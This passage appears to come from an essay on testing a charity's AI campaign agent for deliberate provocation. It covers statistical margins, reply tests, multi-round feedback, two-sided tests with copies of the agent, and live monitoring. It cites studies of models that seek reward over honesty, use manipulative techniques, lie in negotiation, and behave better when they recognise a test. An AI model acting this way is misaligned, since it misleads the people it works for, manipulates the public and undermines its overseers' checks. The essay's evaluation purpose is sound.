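A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the gap is 40 ± 12 points, or 28 to 52. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that such formulas understate the uncertainty in small tests. When they simulated single proportions from 100 results, 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. The Bayesian method they recommend gives about 27 to 51 points here, so the conclusion doesn't change. Reducing the margin to ±5 points would take about 615 runs under each rule.

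Running the same pair of drafts a hundred times would be a worse mistake, because it would mostly measure the agent's reaction to one joke. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing model evaluations, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times larger when runs repeat the same items. With a margin three times as wide, the gap could be anywhere from 3 to 77 points. It is therefore much better to test the agent on a hundred different disputes than to keep repeating Mill Lane.

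The tester also has to change how the agent is scored. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios. Incentives that altered the payoffs, such as a penalty for misstating a value, changed the models' behaviour considerably, while those that only restated a goal in the prompt had little effect. If the tester only tells the agent that hostile replies no longer matter, the agent might ignore this and so appear not to care about hostility.

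The closest published precedent concerns a different fault, reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe will score well. They took a late version of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies on invented documents. One copy's documents said that its grader rewards finishing the task, and the other's said that it rewards honesty. The first copy broke an explicit promise to be honest 87 percent of the time, and the second did so 9 percent of the time. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 points during training.

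Højmark and colleagues used training to give the model a preference because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in its prompt as a test. Only people who can retrain the model can do this, so a charity that rents a commercial agent has to change the score instead.

### Reward informed support instead of reach

If the reply test finds a large gap, the tester can check whether a better goal would close it. The tester can give the agent the same drafts and forecasts in every run, but score one group of runs by reach and the other by informed support. Informed support could mean the number of new supporters who can describe the plan, minus the number of people the message turned against it.

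In the earlier forecast, Draft A won 120 supporters and mobilised 20 opponents, while Draft C won 100 and mobilised 200. Suppose 90 of Draft A's new supporters can describe the plan, but only 40 of Draft C's can. Subtracting opponents from the supporters who can describe the plan gives Draft A 90 − 20 = 70 and Draft C 40 − 200 = −160. An agent that chose Draft C for its reach should switch to Draft A under this scoring. If it does, the charity can solve much of the problem by changing the agent's goal, but if it doesn't, the charity may need a different model.

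Only real readers can provide reliable figures for a forecast like this. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that a tester could adapt. The Google DeepMind researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. Others read one-sided information cards. Everyone rated their beliefs before and afterwards, and got a chance to act on them. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus payment. For Mill Lane, a tester could show readers Draft A, Draft C or a council leaflet, ask them three questions about the plan and let them decide whether to sign a petition.

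In the policy studies, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers told it to use such techniques, and 8.8 percent did when they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. Maligning a group of people was among the three most common techniques, so a model may write something like Draft C without being asked to.

The extra manipulation didn't make Gemini significantly more persuasive about policy, and across the studies the frequency of manipulative techniques didn't reliably predict success. A test for provocation should therefore separately record how often the agent provokes people and what the provocation achieves, because a joke can wrong drivers even if it doesn't help the charity.

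The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two. A draft that British readers take as gentle teasing might offend people elsewhere, so the tester should recruit readers like the ones the campaign will reach.

### Run many rounds of feedback

An agent might pass both tests on its first day and still learn to provoke people later. To catch this, the tester lets the agent run a practice campaign for 50 rounds. In each round, the agent writes a message, sees its reach and the replies, and revises. After every ten rounds, the tester pauses the campaign and repeats the reply test. If the gap grows from 5 points to 40, the agent has learned to use hostility.

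Unlike in Wan and colleagues' tweet experiment, opponents must be able to reply, since their replies are what the agent might learn to exploit.

A second group of agents should receive shuffled feedback, with each message shown beside another message's figures. If both groups become equally provocative, the cause is probably repetition rather than the reward for hostility.

Two studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, show why this comparison matters. *MoltNet* (2026) found that agents' posts matched their stated personas less well after the agents had received many upvotes, which looks like learning from feedback. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents' later posts moved no closer to their successful posts than to their unsuccessful ones, and the result was similar in randomly shuffled data. Both findings can be true, because an agent can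 drift from its persona without moving towards whatever earned the upvotes.

Fifty rounds with real readers would be expensive and annoy many of them, so most testers will simulate the audience. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The simulated readers were too neutral. They changed their minds more often than people did, but by less, and they misjudged which comments people found convincing. They did better when the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion.

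Pohl and colleagues also warn that simulated opinions may drift further from human ones with every round. A tester could start with opinions from a real survey, then compare the simulated readers with a fresh group of people every ten rounds.

### Put copies on both sides

Campaigns rarely face a silent opponent. In the two-sided test, one copy of the agent works for the charity and another for the drivers' campaign. For comparison, the agent also works for each side against an opponent that always stays civil. The share of its messages that are provocative might look like this:

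| | Working for the charity | Working for the drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Against a civil opponent | 10% | 10% |
| Against a copy of itself | 35% | 20% |

The rise from 10 percent suggests the copies provoke each other. The difference between 35 and 20 percent suggests the agent is more willing to mock drivers than parents, though drivers might just be easier to mock. Repeating the test with an invented dispute, in which both sides have matching arguments and numbers, would help distinguish between these two explanations.

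If both agents maximise reach, provoking each other can raise both their scores, even though mutual provocation left both campaigns worse off in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Every attack by the drivers' agent shows the charity's name to more people, and every reply does the same for the drivers. The copies could therefore keep a row going for weeks without agreeing to, while both principals lose support. The tester should compare each campaign's reach with the support it won.

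In one task, Zaman and colleagues had two copies of the same model divide 100 tokens in proportion to the value each claimed to place on them. A claim more than 10 percent above the true value counted as a lie. When the penalty was high enough to make lying pointless, five of the six models almost stopped lying. Using copies keeps the two sides equally skilled, but Zaman and colleagues caution that mismatched opponents might produce more manipulation, so the charity's agent should also face models from other companies.

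An agent's good result in one kind of task is a poor guide to how it will behave in another. For example, a vendor's evidence that its agent sells kettles honestly doesn't tell you much about how it will campaign for a school street. Zaman and colleagues ranked the six models by how manipulative they were in each of five tasks, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, close to zero. The most manipulative model in debates was the least manipulative in sales.

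### Monitoring a live campaign

Once the campaign starts, the charity can track how much of its reach comes from opponents. Suppose 40,000 people see Draft C: 10,000 through the charity's own post, 2,000 through supporters' shares and 28,000 through drivers' replies. Opponents then supply 70 percent of the reach. The charity should identify opponents by what they have said about the plan, not by their tone, because supporters can be angry and opponents can be polite.

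A high share doesn't prove that the agent meant to provoke anyone, since Draft B might also spread mostly through people who dispute its figure. But it is a good reason to run the reply test on real data, by opening the agent's records and ranking its drafts again without the reach that came from opponents.

The charity can also read the agent's plans before it posts. A note such as "drivers will share this because they hate it" would show that the provocation was deliberate, but an agent could also provoke people deliberately without writing such a note. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of o3 reasoned openly about their grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without any written reasoning about the grader.

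Finally, the charity needs to know what would have happened without the provocation. Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, use a matched baseline for this kind of problem. They simulate each influence campaign twice, with the same population, platform and rules, but leave the campaigners out of one run. The effect, which they call lift, is:

lift = change with the campaign − change without it

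They ran 13 such pairs for each main experiment and counted each pair as one observation, rather than each of the thousands of simulated people, who had all influenced one another.

Suppose support for closing Mill Lane rises from 40 to 46 percent in neighbourhoods that see Draft C, and from 41 to 44 percent in similar neighbourhoods that see no campaign. The lift is 6 − 3 = 3 points, half of what the agent would report if it measured only its own audience.

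Even this comparison overstates the joke's effect, because it measures the whole campaign. To isolate that effect, the charity should compare Draft C with the same campaign using Draft A. If support rises by 7 points where people see Draft A, then choosing Draft C reduced the gain by one point. In a small town, people will also see posts meant for other neighbourhoods, which will make the difference harder to detect. A national campaign could reduce this problem by comparing whole towns.

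### What can go wrong

Simulated audiences can mislead in either direction. The simulated readers in Pohl and colleagues' study were too neutral, which could hide the rewards of provocation, but Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative techniques in Gemini's conversations with simulated people than with real ones. Simulated readers may also have too few ways to respond. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), simulated readers could only like, comment, repost or follow. A driver on Mill Lane might instead report the post or write to a councillor. That study's results are presented as initial evidence for later tests with people, and the same approach is sensible when testing for provocation.

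The AI judges that label messages may favour one side. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had three models score texts on a scale from negative (right-leaning) to positive (left-leaning). A clearly left-leaning text averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, but a balanced text averaged 15.5 instead of zero. The researchers had picked judges with different political leanings, and their scores still agreed closely, so even a politically mixed panel can share a bias.

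Judges can also be more sensitive to attacks on one political side than on the other. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found that larger models given a left-wing or right-wing persona were more sensitive to hate speech against their own side. Even an unbiased judge can be wrong about a single message. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that the average score of three AI judges correlated 0.626 with human ratings of political lean, which is good enough to show a trend across 100 messages but not to judge any one of them.

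*Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how models treat countries in conflict, used two checks that would suit Mill Lane. The researchers rescored everything with a judge from another company, and they hid the countries' names. Neither check changed their conclusions much. A tester could likewise replace "drivers" and "parents" with "Group A" and "Group B", or swap the two words. If the score changes, the judge probably favours a side.

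An agent may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that leading models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that this ability doesn't show whether models notice tests while working. But *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites an Anthropic report that found internal signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. The effect of recognition on behaviour varies in size and direction between models.

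Suppose the agent recognises the test and becomes more careful, so that it picks the provocative draft in 25 and 15 of 100 runs instead of 60 and 20. The gap shrinks to 10 ± 11 points, which the tester can't distinguish from zero. Using records of real campaigns would make the test harder to recognise. The charity should also compare the agent's choices in the test with those in live campaigns, because a large difference would itself be a warning.

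A monitor will also raise false alarms. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 messages, of which 50 are deliberate provocations. A monitor that catches 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest will flag 45 provocations and 95 honest messages. About two-thirds of its flags will be wrong, many of them on blunt, accurate messages like Draft B. A person should therefore review flagged messages before anyone blocks them.

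Every test should also include honest drafts that opponents will hate, and record how often the agent sends them. An agent can narrow its gap in the reply test mostly by learning to avoid arguments. This has happened if, for example, retraining cuts the gap from 40 points to 5 while the share of disputes in which the agent sends an accurate but unwelcome figure falls from 80 percent to 30.
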